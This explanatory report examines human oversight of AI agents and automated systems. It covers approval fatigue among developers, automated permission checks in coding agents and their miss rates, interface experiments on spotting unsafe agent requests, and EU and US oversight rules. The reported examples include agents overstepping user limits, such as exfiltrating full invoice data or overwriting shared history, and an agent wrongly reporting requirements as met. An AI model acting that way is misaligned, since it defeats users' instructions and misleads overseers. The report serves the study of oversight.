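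Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavy users hearing of more problems and approving more carelessly probably does not fully explain it. The survey cannot establish a cause, but it suggests that a careless character is an unlikely explanation and gives little support to the idea that warnings alone would fix the problem.

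Yan's experiment suggests that people can do better when the request is easier to judge. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

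The two figures are not directly comparable. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were improper requests. Some of those requests were mild, such as phoning the airport, which nearly everyone allowed. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that people are incapable of reviewing an agent's actions.

A second group in the same experiment set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked only about 40% of the improper actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the improper requests they were asked about. They felt as much in control as everyone else, so an operator's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control.

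### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents damages the people who supervise them. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument starts from the user's two jobs. She wants the agent to finish her work, but she also has to police it, which slows the work down. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. Because most requests are routine, she comes to judge them automatically, and people do not easily switch to deliberate thought when an unusual one arrives. Over months, she also loses the skill she needs to spot a mistake, as in Bainbridge's irony.

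Approvals may also create a feedback loop, because companies can use them as a signal for training their models. If tired users tend to approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may favour agents that produce such summaries, which in turn make scrutiny less likely. Salerno and colleagues raise a related worry about tools that learn a user's preferences, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a wish to allow the same thing next time.

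The evidence supports the early steps of this argument better than the later ones. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, and practitioners describe the same thing. But a decline within one session points to tiredness or habit, whereas lost skill would show up over months. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting harm comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. They present the feedback loop as a risk, and nobody has yet measured it in coding agents.

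Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which would mean they were supervising differently, not just less. But the number of interruptions, like the approval rate, does not show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

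Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also answer those who expect better explanations to solve the problem, arguing that users rarely study explanations closely and that no screen can make up for an overlong session. Both replies are reasonable, although the first shows only that adaptation will be harder, not that it will fail.

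The proposed remedies change working conditions as well as the interface. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes for a single review. Users could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and assign reviews to someone who gains nothing from a quick approval. That last measure would remove the conflict between finishing the work and reviewing it carefully, but a programmer working alone has no one else to do the review.

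### Handing approval to software

Anthropic chose to show users fewer approval prompts. On 14 August 2026, it made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in this mode on every plan.

In this mode, actions that only read files proceed immediately, as do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions go to the automated check. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

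The main advantage of auto mode is that its check does not become less reliable with repetition. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because the flagged sessions were not a random sample.

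The benefit of automated review also depends on what it replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative was no review. People who were already reading every command carefully stand to gain much less.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, a check that decides in the user's place blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. At those rates, it would block about 12 of the 1,000 commands in the approval-rate example, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. It would approve almost 99% of the commands, a higher share than that approved by the users whom Anthropic suspects of clicking by reflex.

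In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant better than any checker does. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the checks in three coding tools missed more than half of the actions they should have stopped, though the samples were small and included deliberately difficult tasks.

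Under automated review, the user still sets the task, can forbid whole categories of action, can interrupt at any time, and can inspect the result or switch back to prompts. But she no longer decides on most individual actions, and her work becomes supervisory control in the full sense, with long stretches in which nothing requires her attention. Anthropic wrote the more than twenty default rules about what to block, and a user who never edits them leaves those decisions to the company.

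The return to manual approval is therefore a weak safeguard. The user has to judge a difficult case after a period in which she may not have followed the work at all. Fewer prompts did not make people better at answering the important ones when Yan tested a similar arrangement, in which a model handled the easy actions and referred the rest to a person. The model referred all seven improper actions, and people approved 46% of them.

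Coding tools would use human judgement better if they asked for it where the user has information the software lacks, as with plans and ambiguous requests, and made other actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and needed fewer decisions from the user. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone.

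## Experiments that change how an AI agent's work is shown

Showing more of an agent's work may not fix uninformative approval prompts, because most agents already keep a full record of their steps and few people can make good use of it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of agents working on websites. The average record had about twelve steps, and a person checking the agent's answer needed only about three of them. The rest were mostly page loads, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

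A designer can help users by adding facts they lack or by arranging the facts so that they are easier to find and connect. Many redesigns do both, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

### Adding facts and rearranging them

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media, gave each person one of four approval screens, and asked them to allow or refuse 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were unsafe, meaning they broke limits the user had stated at the start of the task.

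In one example, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records. A person who sees only the request cannot tell that it violates the user's instruction.

The basic screen gave a short description of the action. A more detailed one added the exact file, recipient and other settings. The log screen also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The consequence screen had the same facts as the log screen but put the instructions at the top and marked the relevant events. It also showed the combined effect of those events just above the buttons, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and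 would go to the auditor. The participant still had to judge whether this broke the limit.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

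Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the basic screen. Added facts accounted for 22.5 points of the drop and rearrangement for 8.3. Approvals of legitimate requests fell by only about six points, so participants were mostly refusing unsafe requests rather than refusing everything.

The benefit of rearrangement is much less certain than that of added facts. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so rearrangement may have prevented more than half of the unsafe approvals that remained with the log, or it may have had no effect. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

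The evidence for a gain in speed is slightly stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen, which put the facts together for them, than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. Decisions with either screen still took at least twice as long as with the basic one, and people found both much more demanding.

Rearrangement did not change how often participants approved unsafe requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed for such cases and that a diagram of how the agent made each file might work better.

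Participants read accurate statements, which real users would not always have, because monitoring software would have to write them. When the researchers tested their monitor separately, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A user would get no useful statement about a missed violation, and might be less suspicious because the screen looked complete.

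The even split between safe and unsafe requests probably helped as well, because people have good reason to read carefully when half the requests are unsafe. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, which was the only one among many routine prompts. Nobody knows how much the consequence screen would still help if only one request in a hundred were unsafe.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

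Users also need to check an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and can write code. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study looked at how people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three jobs at once. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts at it ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them then got the right answer.

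Next, the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished job. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so part of the gap may be because some tasks were easier. The specification also took the longest to review.

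Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. This helps explain why the flowchart did badly. An agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still misread a price, and a flowchart of its steps would not show the mistake. Yet participants also felt lost when a summary included little about the process.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the specification to the full record. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

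The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. The 41-second difference is about two thirds of the spread in times, which gives the headline effect size of −0.65, a medium effect (negative values mean the new display was faster). The interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it includes zero, or no effect. Across all answers, right and wrong, the new display was only about 12 seconds faster.

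Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (*g* = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 per display. Based on the paper's other averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the two extra correct judgements were on right answers that they had rejected with the old display. The new display therefore helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more.

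Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight for this reason. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a similar experiment on code written by agents, in which the main measure would be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes.

Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so the new display might matter more to someone who only glances at the record. It could help that person notice a doubtful assumption or give them a reason to stop looking.

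Zhang and colleagues also built a tool for checking an agent's work. It reopens the web pages the agent relied on, with the same filters and searches applied, and highlights the evidence. In a study of 14 people, it reduced the time and effort needed for tasks that participants completed correctly. Like the 41-second saving, this result excludes wrong answers, which matter most for oversight.

### Confidence in wrong answers

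More worryingly, the new display in the Grunde-McLaughlin study raised the average confidence of people who missed an error from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85). The effect is large, but the estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The calculation also treats two judgements by the same person as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

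With the old display, people's average confidence was 5.05 for the right answers they accepted and 3.64 for the wrong ones. A user could therefore have taken her own doubt as a sign to look again. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so doubt no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed. The new display put one beside each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark beside those whose status was unknown, and a red cross beside those the answer contradicted. The researchers added these marks by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green check mark beside the error.

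Better displays can make people's confidence more accurate instead of making them overconfident. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants' confidence matched their performance better with each step from the basic screen to the consequence screen. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) reports a similar improvement. In that study, 18 software engineering students judged whether an update to an AI agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. They saw the changes alone, with raw records of the agent at work, or with the results of behaviour tests. The test results reduced both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, and the gap between the students' confidence and their performance shrank from 19 percentage points to 8.

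The source of the evidence may explain these results. The behaviour tests did not depend on the agent's description of its work, and the consequence screen used a separate record of the agent's actions, but the check marks repeated what the agent had said about itself. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies differed in many other ways. An experimenter could test it by showing people the same display with marks from either the agent or an independent checker.

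The display users prefer may not be the one that best helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people six layouts of an AI model's reasoning, some with a planted error. The most popular layout set out a plan and then carried it out, but when it contained an error, participants identified the faulty step 57% of the time, compared with 96% for plain step-by-step reasoning. The layout that split the problem into smaller ones produced the most false alarms, although most people chose it as best for critical evaluation.

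The differences in false alarms rest on few cases because each participant saw each layout only once in this part of the study. Rates of 20.8% and 7.7% amount to about five false alarms and two. The larger gap in finding the faulty step is better evidence that people may like a layout that does not help them. Patriot's assessors had the same problem when they relied on questionnaires from experienced operators.

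### Finding evidence that nobody has displayed

A display can only arrange evidence that already exists, but a programmer checking an agent's code often has to produce the evidence herself by working out what might be wrong and testing for it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people manage this. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the requirements, inspect and edit the code, and run their own tests.

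Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant checked more than was required, so laziness explains few of the misses. But many of these checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work, could not have revealed the fault.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, nor might a sensible-looking test of cancelled charges.

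In 40 of the 71 cases, participants examined a risk that was relevant to the task. In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. Five people had the evidence in front of them but misread it, so displaying information is not enough to give people epistemic access.

Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents was not associated with better results.

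Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defects. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they left a silent defect unfixed. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 51% of the defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first, yet their confidence barely changed. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks and understood the results better. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, and one participant said that seeing his results had made him suspect a trap.

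This study did not compare interfaces, so it cannot show that a better one would have helped, but it does suggest what to try. Dissanayake and colleagues propose displays that explain what a passed check establishes and identify untested requirements. In the refund task, a note reading "no test includes a refund" would have shown participants where to look without requiring the software to find the fault.

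In two of the six tasks, the code failed the automatic checks and a comment explained why. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects they met immediately after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one fault-free task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a warning may renew a person's attention for only a short time.

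### Tutors who doubted that their work mattered

None of these experiments lasted long enough for the novelty of the work to wear off. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. As part of their normal jobs, the tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for statistics exercises. Each week they read anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on at least five of them, describing how the assistant should have behaved.

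After six weeks, the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. Nobody had yet used it to change the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before exposing students to any changes. One tutor complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since he had taken the job to help students.

The researchers then added five features, guided by the framework in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

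The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. They had already been sharing conversations in private channels, so the page met an existing need. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes.

But the work was still repetitive, and the tutors still did not know whether their feedback mattered. They valued seeing the assistant change, and several expected to mind the repetition less if the assistant changed more often. One asked whether the reviews would "be valued and considered". The tutors could not learn this from a redesigned feedback form, because it depended on whether anyone acted on their feedback.

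The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One realised that he had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as a good thing in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard, or show tutors where they disagree, but that someone responsible for the course has to set the standard.

The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, during the busiest part of the semester, and the assistant changed at the same time as the interface. Because only eight people took part, the researchers rightly relied more on discussions than on questionnaire scores. They did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so the study does not show whether more satisfying work meant better oversight.

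### Which conditions improved

Epistemic access improved the most of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Participants caught more unsafe requests when they could see the user's limits and the agent's earlier actions. A clearer layout may also have helped them catch more, and it probably saved time. Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

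The new displays hardly changed participants' causal power. They could already refuse a request or reject an answer, and a better display gave them more reason to use that power without adding to it. Zhang and colleagues' tool is a partial exception, because a user who sees that the agent searched the wrong city can correct the search on the same page. The tutors had little power over the assistant and gained more only through the single revision of its instructions.

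The experiments provide little evidence about self-control, because sessions of 20 minutes to an hour cannot show whether people would stay attentive through months of routine requests. The more informative screens were also more tiring, with average workload scores of 43 to 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for the basic screen. A reviewer who has to answer hundreds of requests might start to skip the extra facts.

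As for fitting intentions, the tutors wanted to help students, and the interface could make the work somewhat more rewarding. But it could not make the work seem worthwhile while most of their feedback went unused, so their trouble with motivation was partly due to a lack of causal power.

Saving 41 seconds on a review improves oversight if the user spends that time checking more of the agent's work, but it does not directly prevent accidents. The new display also made people more confident in work whose errors they had missed, which could lead them to check less.

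The small samples weaken some of these conclusions more than others. Hossain and colleagues recorded unsafe approvals for 66 of 120 requests with the basic screen and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The study was too small to reliably detect the gap between the log and the consequence screen. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 450 unsafe requests per screen, rather than 120, even if every decision were independent.

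A small study also cannot show that a display has no effect. The interval for accuracy in the last Grunde-McLaughlin study runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately worse or much better at judging answers. An improvement is still possible, although nobody has shown one.

The participants were mostly volunteers, students and technology workers, and only the tutors were doing their own jobs. The tutors' study had no planted faults to count, and the studies that planted faults asked people to review work in which they had no stake. A stronger test would plant known faults in people's ordinary work and run long enough for them to stop expecting faults.

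## What the EU AI Act and US weapons policy require of human oversight

Few organisations will plant faults in their own work to test their overseers unless a rule requires it. Two official texts set out what overseers must be able to do: Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons. Both require usable interfaces, but neither specifies how well a person must perform with them.

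The AI Act treats a system as high-risk either because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act excludes military systems, so it would not have applied to the *McCain* or to Patriot, and it mostly leaves cars to separate rules.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An overseer who accepts every recommendation without reading it is arguably misusing the system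 in a foreseeable way, so providers have some reason to design for such overseers too.

Suppose a university buys an AI tool that ranks applicants and asks an admissions officer to oversee it. Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act lists five things the provider must enable her to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first is to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. The officer needs to know if the tool handles foreign school certificates badly, and she needs some way to notice if it starts ranking everyone from one country near the bottom.

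The admissions officer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean that an applicant did better than 80% of the others, or that he has an 80% chance of finishing the degree, and an officer who confuses these meanings will make bad decisions.

The last two abilities concern action. The officer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the tool, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. Almost any halt is safe for a ranking tool. But if a robot arm is holding an engine block above a worker, cutting its power could be the worst thing to do, so this clause requires more than a working stop button.

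Under Article 14(3), the provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out. This division is sensible because a provider cannot control a customer's staffing, but it means the provider has to plan for oversight before it knows how each customer will organise the work. If the university later gives one officer the work of two, as Uber did with its safety drivers, oversight may become ineffective even though the product has not changed.

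Article 14(5) adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of the Article that prescribes a workflow, and it resembles the two-person check that the *McCain* lost when its captain switched to backup mode. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

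### How well Article 14 covers the conditions for control

Sterz and colleagues compared Article 14 with their four conditions and found that it covers most of them. The clauses on overriding and stopping the system correspond to causal power and self-control, while those on understanding it and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias relates to epistemic access and self-control. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

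Little in the Act corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct rather than motives. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's penalties give people a strong incentive to comply. But the penalties fall mainly on companies, so they may do little to motivate a bored or resentful overseer.

Their main criticism is that Article 14(4) seems to be a "loose collection of items" with little consistent structure. It lists a stop button, which is concrete, alongside an understanding of the system's limitations, which could mean almost anything. It also mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission matters because the admissions officer could interpret a low score correctly and still reject a good applicant if someone had uploaded the wrong person's grades.

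Sterz and colleagues also think the mention of automation bias looks out of place, since overseers are subject to many other biases, as well as to exhaustion and poor motivation. This objection is weaker, because automation bias is especially likely when a person supervises a reliable machine. The bigger problem is that the clause requires only awareness. Knowing the risks did not seem to make the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues more careful, and an overseer can understand automation bias and still follow the machine.

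Because the Article is vague, each provider has to work out which of the five abilities its system requires and how far to develop them, and a court may later disagree. Technical standards are meant to reduce this uncertainty, because a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. But Sterz and colleagues warn that the Article gives standards writers too little guidance on what counts as effective, so courts might reject the standards.

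They offer their own four conditions as a better guide for standards bodies and courts. The conditions would help an assessor notice the missing input, for example. But the conditions don't specify how much is enough, so the assessor would still have to decide how many bad rankings the officer should be able to catch.

### A later start for Article 14

Article 14 does not yet apply. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules without changing Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the admissions tool, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products.

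The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues observed that work on them was at an early stage and limited to a few general guidelines. The new regulation also cites the slow appointment of national authorities, and it requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market before the rules apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every unit of the same model, so a provider that has sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

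The effect of the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Patriot's crews became supervisors through a long series of upgrades, none of which looked decisive. If regulators judge each software update separately, a system could change its overseer's job just as gradually while staying exempt.

The amendments also narrowed the reach of Article 14. AI in machinery, which could include a factory robot arm, moves to the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For some other products, the Commission may limit Article 14's requirements where existing product law already protects people at least as well.

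A more general duty on AI literacy became weaker. Organisations that provide or use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The separate duty in Article 26(2) to give overseers the training they need will matter more as a result.

### The interface rules in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the first version, from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises and can override it, as with Patriot in automatic mode. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive's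 glossary does not define this phrase.

The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. These requirements are meant to let operators make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets.

Puscas warns against taking "readily understandable" to mean simple. Designers who do so may concentrate on details such as colours and font sizes, which an expert she interviewed said matter but are "not the place to start". She does not recommend complicated displays either. In her view, operators first need a good mental model of the weapon, including how much it does by itself, whether it is behaving properly and how its behaviour may change. Both the display and the training have to support that model.

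The 2023 version partly addresses her concern. The 2012 wording that Puscas quotes required only that the interface be readily understandable to trained operators. The new version adds that the interface could, for example, clearly indicate which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. A tester can check this by stopping a simulation and asking the operator what the weapon will do next. The director whose order led to the F/A-18 shootdown would have failed this test, because he did not expect the launchers to fire as soon as they were ready.

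The word "trained" makes the rule harder to assess, because an interface may be clear to an instructor with ten years' experience but baffling to a crew that has had only the usual course. A fair test would need operators with the training that units actually receive, including new arrivals.

The 2023 version changed the second rule's requirement from "traceable" feedback to "transparent" feedback. The glossary defines neither word. Traceable feedback could mean a record that lets an investigator reconstruct what happened, while transparent feedback sounds more like something the operator can see at the time, which would be much more useful to a crew with ten seconds to decide. But the *McCain*'s small green text correctly showed which station had the steering, so its designers could have argued that it was transparent.

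Clear procedures can also fail when the operator misunderstands the system. The *McCain*'s emergency procedure correctly began with the red button, but that did not help a helmsman who misunderstood what the button did. A procedure for deactivating a weapon would need to work even when the operator is wrong about the weapon's current mode, since she is most likely to need it then.

### The testing rules and their exceptions

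The directive requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour.

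Testers must also identify any new operating states that an update creates and check that the update has not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's operational test office can order further tests of each new state, or of the whole system. These rules address the gradual change that Patriot's assessors missed, at least for the weapon's own behaviour, but they do not explicitly require anyone to check how an update has changed the operator's job.

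The directive's strongest rule on human performance applies just before a weapon enters service. Three senior officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgment. This requires evidence from people using the weapon, not just a description of its console. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise that judgment, but this certification does not show how well they do it.

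One exemption from this senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery that protects a base from missiles in automatic mode seems to qualify. The general rules on interfaces and testing still apply to exempt weapons, but the three officials do not have to verify the demonstration.

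The exemption removes the strictest check on supervision from weapons that give their supervisors very little time to act. It has a practical basis, because these weapons have to react faster than a person can and the American military has used them for decades. They also have to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which unusually sets a time limit as well as requiring a means of stopping. But the Patriot shootdowns involved one of these weapons, and its long history of use had made crews trust it too much.

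The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can learn little about how this works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems.

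### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and called for faster use of AI in intelligence and warfare, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported that the deadline was in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 rules may no longer be current.

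The order worried Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes his concern as unintended harm to Americans and their allies, and the Patriot shootdowns killed people from both groups.

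Shorter testing would not necessarily make oversight worse, since a short trial with typical crews and planted errors could reveal more than a long trial without either. But trials with people take time to arrange and are hard to automate, so they are obvious candidates for cuts when a programme is short of time.

Congress may also set rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive. The Senate's version is more specific and leaves the Pentagon less discretion. The article describes the legislation's path through the full Congress as uncertain.

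### Human control in the UN talks

Governments have also discussed human control of autonomous weapons at the United Nations. A group of governmental experts has met formally since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Puscas (2022) reports broad agreement that people should keep some control over such weapons, however autonomous they are. But states disagreed about what control means and which weapons to ban.

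In 2019 the group adopted guiding principles by consensus. Under one of them, interaction between people and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and this interaction may take various forms and occur at different stages of a weapon's life. The group's report that year listed "readily understandable human-machine interfaces and controls" among possible ways to reduce risk, alongside rigorous testing and training. The United States had repeatedly recommended its own directive's interface rules to the group.

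By 2020 the discussion had settled on three broad means of control. A commander can limit the weapon itself, for example by restricting the types of target it may attack, or limit where and for how long it operates. An operator can also supervise the weapon during use. The group noted in its report that effective control need not mean direct manual control.

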